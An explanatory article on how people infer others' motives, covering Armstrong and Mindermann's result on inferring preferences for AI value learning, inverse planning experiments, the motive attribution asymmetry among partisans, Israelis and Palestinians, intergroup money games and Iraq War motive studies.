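# How political opponents judge each other's motives, and whether people agree on what others want

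## Reading motives from behaviour, and the claim that people agree

Motive attribution is inferring why someone did something from what they did. People routinely make such inferences about colleagues, strangers and governments, mostly without noticing. In a conflict, each side often attributes its own actions to care or principle, and the other side's to hatred, self-interest or bad faith. Psychologists, political scientists and historians have looked for this pattern in many settings, including party politics, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the argument over the Iraq War and Cold War diplomacy.

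These cases raise the more general question of whether people agree about what others want. It seems obvious that they agree about what a man wants when he runs after a departing bus, but much less obvious that they agree about what a government wants when it goes to war. The question also matters to computer scientists who work on value learning, which means having a machine infer what people value from their behaviour, words or judgments. A machine learns poorly from people whose judgments contradict each other.

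### One act, many motives

Suppose a chess player moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it, and goes on to lose. She probably wanted to win and overlooked the pawn, but she may have wanted to lose because her opponent is seven years old. Watching more of the game may not settle it, since any blunder by a weak player trying to win could also be a deliberate move by a strong player trying to lose.

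Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this ambiguity into mathematical form (published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018 as Mindermann and Armstrong). They represent a person using three mathematical objects. The policy, π, lists what the person would do in every situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns wants into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so p(R) = π.

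An observer who wants to know the reward can see at most the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R there is some planner p with p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it receives. So behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what a person wants. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. They compare the result to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without some further assumption.

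This is a problem for a machine acting on the person's behalf. The machine's regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, the person's behaviour can't rule out a reward function on which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Scientists constantly face this problem, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data, and they usually handle it by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference fails here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, and they show that some very short programs give accounts of a human being that nobody would accept. In one, the chess player wants nothing and just makes the moves she makes. In another, all she wants at each turn is to make the move she in fact makes.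 Both take barely more code than a description of her behaviour.

A more troubling rival explanation reverses both the reward and the planner. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so (−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A person who wants R and pursues it in manner p behaves exactly like one who wants the reverse of R and pursues it in the reverse manner, and the second description is only about two minus signs longer. By this measure, the hypothesis that a party wants to help the poor and goes about it sensibly is about as simple as the hypothesis that it wants to harm the poor and bungles it every time.

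Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account people would call reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones. Their evidence is mostly about how much detail a reasonable account would need. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of that shift and the reason it seems larger for chocolate than for wine, as well as the same kind of detail for every other bias.

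Critics objected to this part of the argument. One argued in an online discussion of the paper that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Any history of the universe also has silly explanations, such as an empty beginning plus a law that lists everything that happens next, yet nobody concludes that physicists should stop preferring simple theories. The critic added that human behaviour is very complicated, so the reasonable account of it could be complicated and still be the shortest. Armstrong replied that a physicist who could predict everything would have no work left to do, whereas someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which of the person's actions to count as aims and which as mistakes. He also conceded that the formal support for this part of the argument is much weaker. The critic seems right that the paper leaves a gap here, but the argument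 from the two minus signs doesn't depend on this part.

A commenter called Veedrac accepted the point about minus signs but doubted that it applies to physical people. Veedrac suggested that simplicity might distinguish a person who competently seeks a good outcome from one who seeks a bad outcome with perfect incompetence. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, answered that "this person has preferences R" is a stance an observer takes towards the person for some purpose, not a fact about the physical world. On this view, an alien intelligence could predict human behaviour flawlessly and conclude that humans are fully rational without making an error. Philosophers who think desires are real states of the brain will resist this strong claim, but they still need to explain how to identify those desires, and behaviour alone isn't enough to do so.

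Later technical researchers have mostly accepted the result and looked for extra information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, to learn how wants relate to behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, also fixes one unknown to solve for another, but it assumes the link between wants and behaviour instead of learning it. In its example, an agent must choose between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. If the agent is known to want a cure and to choose optimally, an experimenter can vary the probability of the hidden condition, note the probability at which the agent switches treatments, and calculate what the agent believes about their effects.

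### Armstrong's answer: shared machinery

People often read one another's motives successfully. Nobody watching the chess player gets stuck on the possibility that she might want nothing. If the theorem is right, people must be relying on assumptions about what others want, or how rational they are, that behaviour alone cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

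In a short essay of February 2019, *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong gives examples of judgements about other people that he says almost everyone would accept, including the person being judged. Someone who goes red in the face, shouts at you and then hits you is probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. A friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. People can make these judgements without a brain scan. Armstrong explains the agreement by saying that "natural selection is lazy". Humans all use much the same cognitive machinery to assess each other, and each person also judges others with the machinery they use on themselves.

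He draws from this a normative assumption that a machine could use. If G and H are both human, G's model of H's wants and rationality carries information about H's actual wants and rationality. A machine that adopts this assumption can ask people what others want and how rational they are, so it doesn't have to start from behaviour alone.

The claim is that observers agree with each other about a third person, and also that they agree with that person's own view. These two parts are easy to confuse. Both are true in the case of the secret. But observers could all agree on why a politician cast a vote while the politician sincerely gives a different reason, and their agreement would then be a poor guide to what the politician wants.

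The three examples are also very easy, because the cues are strong, the conclusions are modest, and nobody loses anything by accepting them. Observers can agree that the man who shouts and hits is angry and still disagree about whether he is a bully or someone defending his brother. In a political dispute, people are usually fighting over that second question. A commenter on the essay made the related point that anger, seen from outside, could be a friend's passing tantrum, a piece of theatre or an act of war.

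Armstrong says that agreement varies between cultures, between individuals and even within one individual, and his paper with Mindermann lists some evidence. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice in a well-known gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong also limits the claim to typical situations. His exceptions are exotic, such as people who have rewritten their own minds, or artificial beings unlike any human. By that standard, a neighbour who votes for the other party is typical, so the claim ought to cover him.

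### Inverse planning

Psychologists have a formal account of how this machinery might work, and they have tested it. The account goes by the name of inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and asks which goals and beliefs would have led them to choose it. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

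P(goal | actions, setting) ∝ P(actions | goal, setting) × P(goal | setting)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing the actions. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how probable these actions would be if that were the goal. Multiplying the two for each possible goal and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, which is how probable the observer thinks each goal is after seeing the actions.

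Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the account with animations of a small circle moving through a maze. The maze was a 17-by-9 grid with three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall in the way that was solid in some versions and had a gap in others. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 of these animations, each stopping partway, and rated how likely each goal was at that moment.

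When the wall was solid and the circle went round it, participants rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because going round fitted either goal equally well. When the wall had a gap, the direct route to B ran through it, so when the circle went round anyway, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. To apply the rule to the second case, suppose the two goals start out equally likely, and that the probability of going round is 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.4 if it is B (invented figures, but of about the right size). The posterior is then two to one in favour of A.

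To calculate a likelihood, the researchers needed a planner, and they chose a roughly rational one. In their models the circle picks each step with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is higher for steps that bring the goal closer with less effort, and β sets how reliably the circle picks the better steps. If β and all the values change sign together, every probability stays the same, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's pair of minus signs again. Baker and colleagues kept β positive and told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens moving towards goals. Participants had only to work out the destination, because the experiment had already fixed much of what the theorem does not determine.

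In one further experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier point. In another, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with three inverse planning models and with a crude rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the circle last moved towards. The correlations were as follows.

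| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goals that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb: latest movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each column fits very well, but it isn't the same model in every column. In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model. The difference came from a few trials where the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path wasn't. On those trials people used the whole path, as inverse planning requires.

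Results for more complicated scenes are mixed. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), people watched an agent gather parts and guessed which product it meant to build. The full inverse planning model correlated with their guesses at 0.765, and the fit grew worse as the tasks became more complex. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, did better by giving their model a body with arms and some knowledge of how blocks fall. It matched the average judgments of 60 people at 0.88 when they inferred goals and actions from someone rearranging blocks, and at 0.93 when a further experiment asked 60 people whether the builder had used one hand or two. This is an advance on studies of circles in a grid, but the agent's goal is still an uncontentious one, a particular arrangement of blocks.

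### Averages and individuals

All of these models were fitted to average ratings, which can hide disagreement among participants. If a model gives A and B even odds and the mean rating matches, the participants may all have been unsure, or half may have been certain of A and the other half certain of B.

A model can closely fit people's average rating even when the people agree only weakly with one another. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r on average, the mean of n people's ratings has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), and a model can't be expected to correlate with that mean at more than the square root of that reliability. For Baker and colleagues' first experiment, a fit of 0.97 to the mean of 16 people implies an average correlation between any two of them of at least about 0.5. For Shah and colleagues' question about hands, a fit of 0.93 to the mean of 60 people implies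 a minimum of only about 0.1. The true agreement was probably well above these minimums, at least in the mazes, where most of the paths were easy to read, but the reported fits can't establish that.

Direct figures on agreement come from research on a related question, whether an act was intentional. Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, report a 1997 study by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe in which people read descriptions of 20 behaviours and rated how intentional each one was. The ratings of any two people correlated at 0.64 on average, which means that two people taken at random shared about 40 percent of the variation in their answers. One person's ratings correlated with those of the rest of the group at 0.80. The reliability of the group as a whole was 0.99, but this does not mean that individuals were nearly unanimous.

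Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the study with 46 people and then with 817, and also found high agreement both times. Participants who took the actor's point of view rated the behaviours as more intentional, on average, than those who took an observer's. This difference bears on the second part of Armstrong's claim because it suggests that actors and observers see even everyday behaviour somewhat differently.

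Malle and Knobe's work also shows that people distinguish desire from skill, much as one must distinguish the reward from the planner. In one story, a beginner at darts hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, and then misses badly. Most readers (77 percent) thought he wanted to hit it, but only 16 percent said he hit it intentionally. When the beginner instead hit it twice in a row, 55 percent said the first hit was intentional. Readers took the evidence of skill into account, but they were still almost evenly divided on whether that hit was intentional.

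It is easier to judge that an act was intentional than to judge what it was for. Nobody doubts that a senator who votes for a war does so on purpose, but people argue about why. Observers usually have a side in that argument, unlike the people who watched circles, blocks and darts.

Bayes' rule shows how much an observer's side could matter. When the circle walked round the wall, the evidence favoured A by two to one. An observer who had started out nine to one against A would now give it a probability of 18 percent, while one who had started out nine to one in favour would give it 95 percent. Both saw the same walk, agreed on what it was evidence for and calculated correctly. Nobody watching a maze has a reason to start from such a lopsided prior, but someone with a long history of grievance against the people they are judging may well do so. This leaves open whether the agreement that Armstrong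 relies on survives when the observers belong to rival groups.

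## Love and hate in party politics and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Members of rival groups disagree systematically about each other's motives. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked Americans, Israelis and Palestinians why their own side took part in a conflict and why the other side did. People mostly attributed their own side's involvement to ingroup love (care for their own group) and the other side's to outgroup hate (hostility towards the rival group). Waytz and colleagues named this pattern the motive attribution asymmetry.

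The researchers call the asymmetry a bias, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way, not an error. Someone who thinks that her side acts from love and the other side from hate may be right, but if both sides think this, at least one of them is wrong.

### Democrats and Republicans

The first of the five studies involved 285 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first thought about their own party and the opposing one. Half of them, chosen at random, then rated how much each of six feelings motivated their own party in times of conflict, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The other half rated the opposing party. Three items measured love (empathy, compassion and kindness for people in the party being rated), and three measured hate (dislike, indifference and hatred towards people in the other party).

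On average, participants rated their own party 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate, and the opposing party 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate. Individual ratings overlapped a good deal. If they roughly followed a bell curve, a random person's hate score for the opposing party would be higher than another random person's hate score for their own party about 72 percent of the time.

Only 19 percent of the sample, about 54 people, leaned Republican. The averages therefore mostly reflect what Democrats thought of both parties, and on their own they would also be consistent with Republicans really being more hateful. Waytz and colleagues found no sign that the pattern differed by party, but with so few Republicans they could have detected only a large difference.

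The love items are also narrow. They cover only whether a party feels kindly towards its own members, so a Democrat who thinks her party fights for people without health insurance, or for the constitution, cannot say so. Respondents also cannot answer that a party acts from self-interest. One of the three hate items is about indifference, which is an odd thing to count as hate. The hate items had low reliability (0.59, against 0.84 for the love items), though the results held when Waytz and colleagues dropped the indifference item.

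### Israelis and Palestinians

In the second study, interviewers telephoned 497 Israelis, most of them Jewish. In the third, they spoke face to face with 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. They reminded people that Palestinians had fired rockets into Israel, that Israelis had bombed Gaza, and that many on each side supported these attacks. Then they asked two questions about why many Israelis supported the bombing: "Is it because of their love of Israel?" and "Is it because they hate Palestinians?" They also asked a matching pair of questions about Palestinian support for the rockets. Answers ran from 1 (certainly no) to 4 (certainly yes), so an average above 2.5 is closer to yes than to no.

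Everyone judged both sides, which makes it possible to compare each people's account of itself with the other's account of it.

| Suggested motive | Israelis' average answer | Palestinians' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis support bombing out of love of Israel | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Israelis support bombing out of hatred of Palestinians | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians support rockets out of love of Palestine | 2.23 | 3.34 |
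| Palestinians support rockets out of hatred of Israelis | 3.27 | 3.29 |

The Israelis drew a sharp contrast between the two sides' motives. The Palestinians drew a weaker one because they rated their own side's love and hate as almost equal. Waytz and colleagues suggest that a less powerful group living under oppression may find it more acceptable to express anger and hatred.

Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that Israelis and Palestinians gave practically the same answer about how far hatred explains Palestinian support for rockets, though they disagreed about whether love explains it too. They disagreed about Israelis mostly over hatred, where the gap was 1.15 points, compared with 0.33 for love. So only the Palestinians saw more hatred in the other side than that side admitted to. Small differences between the columns mean little, because the surveys were in different languages, one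 by telephone and the other in person.

Interviewers also made people choose which motive mattered more. Among those who gave an answer, 72 percent of Israelis chose love as their own side's main motive, and 90 percent chose hatred as the Palestinians' main motive. Among Palestinians, 58 percent chose love as their own side's main motive, and 83 percent chose hatred as the Israelis' main motive.

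The percentages in Waytz and colleagues' *Supporting Information* allow a rough calculation of how often two people would agree. An Israeli and a Palestinian picked at random would give the same answer about the rockets 44 percent of the time and about the bombing 35 percent of the time, less often than two coin tosses would match (50 percent). Two Israelis would agree about the Palestinians 82 percent of the time, and two Palestinians would agree about the Israelis 72 percent of the time. They would agree less often about their own side's main motive (60 percent for two Israelis and 51 percent for two Palestinians).

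Armstrong expected observers to agree with one another and with the person they were judging. Here, people agreed most with their compatriots about the enemy, and the enemy mostly rejected their view. Waytz and colleagues conclude that these judgments are "biased, if not erroneous", because they conflict with the other side's own account. But people have reasons to flatter their own side, so a group's account of itself is a doubtful standard for judging what others say about it.

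### Hatred and willingness to negotiate

In the fourth study, 498 other Israelis judged why a typical Palestinian supported firing rockets. They again rated hate (3.29) above love (2.52) as a motive. Waytz and colleagues combined each person's ratings and forced choice into a single score, with higher scores for favouring hate over love, and compared it with the person's views on peace.

Israelis with higher scores were less willing to negotiate over refugees, Jerusalem and borders, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so the score and willingness to negotiate shared about 5 percent of their variation. The score also correlated weakly with optimism about a peace agreement (−0.10), willingness to vote for a two-state deal (−0.15) and the belief that Palestinians can't change their basic character (0.27). Among the Americans in the fifth study, the correlation with willingness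 to negotiate was −0.05, too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

The paper's title says that the asymmetry drives conflict, but these correlations cannot establish that. An Israeli who has watched several rounds of talks fail may first decide that negotiation is hopeless and only then conclude that the other side is acting from hatred.

When Waytz and colleagues analysed the two ratings separately instead of as a single score, both correlated negatively with willingness to negotiate, hate at −0.32 and love at −0.11. Israelis who believed that Palestinians acted from love of Palestine were, if anything, slightly less willing to negotiate, perhaps because people who love a land seem unlikely to give up part of it. Americans who saw love in the other party were slightly more optimistic. Teaching people to see their enemies' love would therefore probably not make them more willing to compromise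 in every conflict.

Waytz and colleagues also tried two simple remedies in this study. They asked some participants to imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks about events, and others to imagine how that person cares for family and grieves for the dead. Neither exercise changed the ratings of love and hate.

### Paying for accuracy

In the fifth study, offering money changed how people rated the opposing party. The participants were 331 Democrats and Republicans, again recruited online, and only 20 percent were Republicans. Waytz and colleagues excluded people who described themselves as moderate or in between. Participants first rated their own party on two love items (empathy and compassion) and two hate items (dislike and animosity). Before participants rated the opposing party, the researchers told them all that they would compare their answers with the motives that members of that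 party had reported for themselves. They also told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the most accurate in that group would receive a $12 bonus.

Without the bonus, participants rated the opposing party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. With it, the pattern reversed, and they rated the party 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love. The incentive was tiny, worth about seven cents per person on average, because about 164 people competed for one prize.

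The study measured accuracy by how closely people's guesses agreed with what opponents said about themselves. It did not measure the parties' actual motives. The self-ratings can still help show whether the bonus brought people's guesses closer to what opponents said. Republicans rated their own party at 4.02 for love and 4.23 for hate, and the published averages imply that Democrats gave theirs about 4.8 and 4.1. The bottom row of the table combines these self-ratings, with more weight on the Republicans' because most participants were Democrats guessing about Republicans. It is only a rough estimate because the sample had so few Republicans.

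| Ratings of the opposing party | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| With the bonus | 4.70 | 4.35 |
| What opponents said of themselves (estimate) | 4.2 | 4.2 |

On average, unpaid participants overestimated hate by about 1.1 points and underestimated love by about 0.3. Competing for the bonus nearly removed the error about hate, bringing it within 0.2 points, but led participants to overestimate love by about 0.5.

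Waytz and colleagues think the bonus improved people's judgment by making them try harder to see the other party's point of view. Afterwards, the bonus group was more optimistic about political compromise (3.52 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale) and less inclined to think that opponents can't change. This supports the explanation, because people who had merely guessed at others' answers would have no obvious reason to become more hopeful. But these effects were small, and willingness to negotiate did not reliably increase. The Israelis in the fourth study also did not change their ratings when Waytz and colleagues explicitly asked them to take the other side's perspective, which counts against the explanation, though theirs was a far more violent conflict.

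The unpaid participants may also have answered partly to support their own side. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested this idea on the economy, which people describe more favourably when their own party holds the presidency. They proposed that partisans give answers that suit their party even when they know, or could work out, that the truth is less flattering. A small reward for accuracy might be enough to stop this, which would explain how the bonus could change people's answers without giving them any new facts about their opponents.

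Payment doesn't always weaken partisan answers, however. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (2024), 350 Mechanical Turk workers judged 20 short messages about research findings, half of which the researchers had altered to contradict the real result. Some workers received a ten-cent bonus for each message they classified correctly, but partisan belief persisted. Perhaps cheering accounts for less of people's partisan answers when they know little about the matter and have to rely on what their side would lead them to expect.

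The simplest explanation is that the bonus led participants to answer a different question. Unpaid participants could say what they thought motivated the other party, but those who wanted the money had to predict what its members would say about themselves. A Democrat who is certain that Republicans hate Democrats may still expect Republicans to claim that they act from compassion, and she can give that answer without changing her mind. The overestimate of love fits this explanation well, since participants seem to have expected their opponents to describe themselves more favorably than they did. This is different from trying to please the experimenters, because the instructions told participants exactly which answers would earn the bonus.

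All three explanations could be partly true. To tell them apart, researchers could ask people for their own opinion again once the prize was no longer at stake. The experiment shows that people who attribute hatred to their opponents can give a kinder account of them when they have a reason to, but not that they believe that account.

### Why opponents look hateful

Waytz and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the asymmetry. One is that people see their opponents mostly during conflict. People tend to show affection among family and friends, where their rivals are absent, and anger in front of those rivals. Even someone who generalised honestly from what she had seen would notice her opponents' hatred and miss their love. The other is motivated reasoning, in which people want to think well of their own group and badly of the other, and reason toward those conclusions. Waytz and colleagues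 consider their results consistent with both.

The Israeli and Palestinian ratings only partly support the idea that hatred is visible and love is hidden. If that idea is right, each side should judge the other's hatred about right and underestimate its love. Israelis' ratings of Palestinians fit this pattern when compared with what Palestinians said about themselves. But when rating Israelis, the two sides disagreed mainly about hatred, which should have been easy to see. Either Palestinians overestimated Israeli hatred or Israelis understated it.

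Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found that feelings of threat are related to only one half of the asymmetry. They surveyed 635 Democrats and Republicans in December 2018 and 641 more in 2019, and questioned 500 of the second group again three months later. As in the first American study, each person rated only one party. Hughes and Stewart replaced the troublesome item about indifference with one about disdain, and the hate items were then highly consistent with one another (0.92).

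They describe their study as the first replication of the asymmetry, and it clearly succeeded. They measured the size of the pattern with partial eta squared, the share of the variation an effect accounts for once other measured effects are set aside. It was 0.258 in the first sample, 0.263 in the second and 0.324 at the follow-up, compared with 0.23 in Waytz and colleagues' first study.

Participants also said how far they agreed with 24 statements about the threat from the other party, for example that it holds too many positions of power. Hughes and Stewart subtracted each person's hate rating from their love rating and compared the resulting score with how threatened the person felt. People who felt more threatened thought worse of the other party's motives. Each standard deviation of extra threat went with a score about 1.2 points lower in the first sample, 0.9 in the second and 0.8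 at the follow-up. Among people rating their own party, the difference was less than 0.05 points every time.

This result is unusual, because research on groups more often finds that bias comes from favouring one's own side. The result doesn't establish that threat causes suspicion. People who believe that their opponents hate them have good reason to feel threatened, and saying that the other party has too much power is already close to complaining about it. Threat in the first 2019 survey did predict harsher ratings of the other party three months later, by about 0.5 points. But Hughes and Stewart did not adjust for people's initial ratings, so the same people may simply have stayed both threatened and suspicious.

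### Helping and harming in games

These ratings cannot show which side is right about the motives. Researchers have looked for better evidence in games played for money, where helping one's own group and harming the other can be separate choices.

In an older game, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, each player belongs to a small team and can either keep some money or pay it into a pool. The pool benefits the player's team and costs the other team, so a player might pay out of love for one team or hate for the other. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, added a second pool that helps the player's team just as much without affecting the other team. Contributions to the harmful pool were about 30 percent when it was the only one and about 6 percent when players also had the harmless one, so most of the apparent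 aggression in the original game was apparently a wish to help the team.

Those teams were artificial, and their members had no history of conflict. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) ran the game with 395 German football fans and then with 1,550 students who supported political parties. Among the fans, 56 percent chose the harmless pool and 23 percent the harmful one. Fans were no more likely to choose the harmful pool when they faced their club's bitterest rival.

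Weisel and Böhm also ran a version in which the second pool helped both teams, and helped the player's own team as much as the first pool did. The hostile choice was now to withhold help from the other team that would have cost nothing extra. Overall, 35 percent of the fans made that choice, and 60 percent did when facing their club's great rival. Students facing supporters of the NPD, a far-right party that most of them considered immoral, made the most hostile choices. Of the students who contributed at all, about half chose the harmful pool in the first version, and 85 percent withheld free help in the second.

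People showed much more hostility when it meant refusing to help than when it meant doing harm, and moral opposition increased both. But these choices leave the motive partly open. Weisel and Böhm count a refusal to help as outgroup hate, though a fan who refuses may only want his own team to come out ahead. A follow-up study, *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, examined whether the two hostile choices have the same motive. It also found that people became less inclined to harm the other group after being given a chance to help it, which makes the choice to harm an imperfect sign of settled hatred.

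Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, measured the two motives separately. People divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member of their own group and a member of the other group. Among 425 supporters of the American parties, both measures helped predict who would pay into the harmful pool, but together they explained only about 4 percent of the variation.

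In another of their studies, 236 Americans made these choices for the pair of groups they thought was most in conflict and the pair they thought was least in conflict. They favoured their own group over the other slightly more in the high-conflict pair, but they were no more generous to their own group at their own expense. This is close to what Hughes and Stewart found with ratings. But Böhm and colleagues found the reverse among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who live with lethal raids and border fighting. People near the border, where more had taken part in recent violence, were more generous to their own group than people further away, but no more hostile to the enemy. Feeling threatened by a rival party may affect people quite differently from living close to a war.

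In *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) had 494 American partisans play a game in which hurting someone brought no gain. The study took place in the autumn of 2024, close to the presidential election. One player could keep $2.50 or hand it over. If the player handed it over, a second player received $2.50 regardless and decided whether the first would get $3.75 or nothing. Only 8 percent left a supporter of their own party with nothing, but 34 percent did this to an opponent. Participants treated their own party's supporters about the same as strangers whose politics they didn't know, so the difference came from hostility to opponents rather than favouritism towards their own side.

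Participants also predicted how others would behave, so their beliefs could be tested without relying on how people describe themselves. They badly underestimated the fairness of both parties. They expected 36 percent of opponents to treat them fairly, when 66 percent did, and 68 percent of their own party's supporters to do so, when 92 percent did. The difference they predicted between the parties was 32 percentage points, close to the true difference of 26. Their low estimate for opponents therefore doesn't by itself show that the motive attribution asymmetry is an error.

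Fetchenhauer and colleagues also asked participants what they should do. Of those who left an opponent with nothing, 46 percent chose the most extreme answer, that they definitely ought to send that person no money. These participants thought they were doing the right thing, though the opponent would see it as hatred. People can't report this motive on a questionnaire that offers only love and hate.

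## The Iraq War and other disputes where opponents look self-interested

A choice between love and hate also leaves out self-interest, which people often suspect in their political opponents. The Iraq War gave psychologists a good opportunity to study this suspicion. Before the invasion of March 2003, President George W. Bush's administration argued that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. When searchers found no stockpiles, Americans disagreed bitterly about why Bush had really gone to war.

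### Why Bush went to war

*On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions* (Reeder, Pryor and colleagues, 2005) reported four studies of how people explain the motives of those who disagree with them. In the first two, Americans and Canadians judged Bush's motives for starting the Iraq War. Opponents of the war thought his motives were more selfish than its supporters did. *Disagree About Iraq?* (Vedantam, 2007), a *Washington Post* column, gave some figures from Glenn Reeder's research on Americans.

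| Motive attributed to Bush | Supporters of the war | Opponents of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | nearly 75% | under 40% |
| Doing good | 70% | 27% |
| A hidden motive | 11% | 50% |

Supporters and opponents of the war clearly disagreed, but the opponents also disagreed among themselves. Half of them saw a hidden motive and half did not, so two opponents picked at random would agree on that question half the time, compared with about 80 percent of the time for two supporters. More than a quarter of the opponents thought Bush was trying to do good, so people could reject the war without thinking badly of him.

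These figures don't show that opposing the war made people suspicious of Bush. Some people probably distrusted him first, perhaps since the disputed election of 2000, and opposed the war because they didn't believe his reasons for it.

That explanation works less well for the later studies, in which Reeder and colleagues asked about the motives of ordinary citizens and then of people on either side of the disputes over abortion and gay marriage. Respondents again attributed worse motives to those who disagreed with them, but few people form a view on abortion because they distrust the strangers who hold the opposite one. It is also odder to accuse ordinary citizens of self-interest, since they usually have much less to gain from a policy than a president does. According to Vedantam, supporters and critics of the war were equally prone to think that people who agreed with them were acting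 on principle and that people who disagreed were acting from narrow self-interest.

The pattern appeared mostly among people highly involved in the issue. This suggests that agreement about motives depends on the stakes, as we would expect from the contrast between mazes and politics. The less involved aren't necessarily better judges, though. They may agree with each other because they know little about the people they are judging and choose answers near the middle of the scale. The highly involved have probably met more activists and read more of what the other side says, though much of it may have reached them through their own side.

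### From disagreement to suspicion

Psychologists often explain these judgements by naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross, 1995) describes it as a conviction that reality is there for any reasonable person to see. Ward and Ross set out the idea elsewhere in three steps. A person first believes that she sees the facts objectively. She then expects others to reach the same conclusions if they have the same information and think rationally. When someone still disagrees, she concludes that he must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

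The kindest of these explanations, that he is uninformed, is also the easiest to test, because she can tell him what she knows. But in a talk described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross warned that people enter a dialogue expecting their opponents to agree once they have heard the truth. If the opponents listen and still disagree, they look biased rather than uninformed, so a sincere attempt at persuasion can leave both sides more suspicious than before.

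People may also rule out ignorance too early. *Political polarization*, a 2023 paper, connects this problem to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining that others don't know what you know. Someone who assumes her opponents have seen the same evidence as her has to explain their conclusion in some other way, such as by selfishness or stupidity. But they may have seen different evidence, including some she hasn't seen.

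It can be reasonable to infer bias from disagreement. Suppose a woman is certain of the answer to a yes-or-no question. She thinks that half of all people are biased about it, that biased people get it right half the time, and that unbiased people get it right 90 percent of the time (all invented figures). By Bayes' rule, she should conclude that someone who disagrees with her has an 83 percent chance of being biased, compared with 36 percent for someone who agrees. An opponent who is equally certain of the opposite answer can make the same calculation about her.

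If she were only 60 percent sure of her own answer, however, disagreement would raise the probability of bias from 50 percent to just 54 percent. Most of her suspicion therefore comes from the first step, her confidence in her own answer. Two people who are each confident can reason correctly from that point and end up accusing each other, though at least one of them was not justified in being so certain.

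People might be less certain if they could notice their own biases, but this is hard. Pronin's review of the research, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, finds that people recognise and even overestimate bias in others while missing it in themselves. One reason is that people judge others' bias by what they do, but look for their own by examining their thoughts, where they find no wish to be unfair. Because bias mostly works unconsciously, looking inward seldom reveals it. So when observers and the person they are judging disagree, contrary to what Armstrong expected, the observers could be right even if the person is sincere.

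### How suspicion affects a quarrel

In *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin argue that disagreement makes people see their opponents as biased, that they then respond more aggressively, and that this response makes them look biased in turn. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral".

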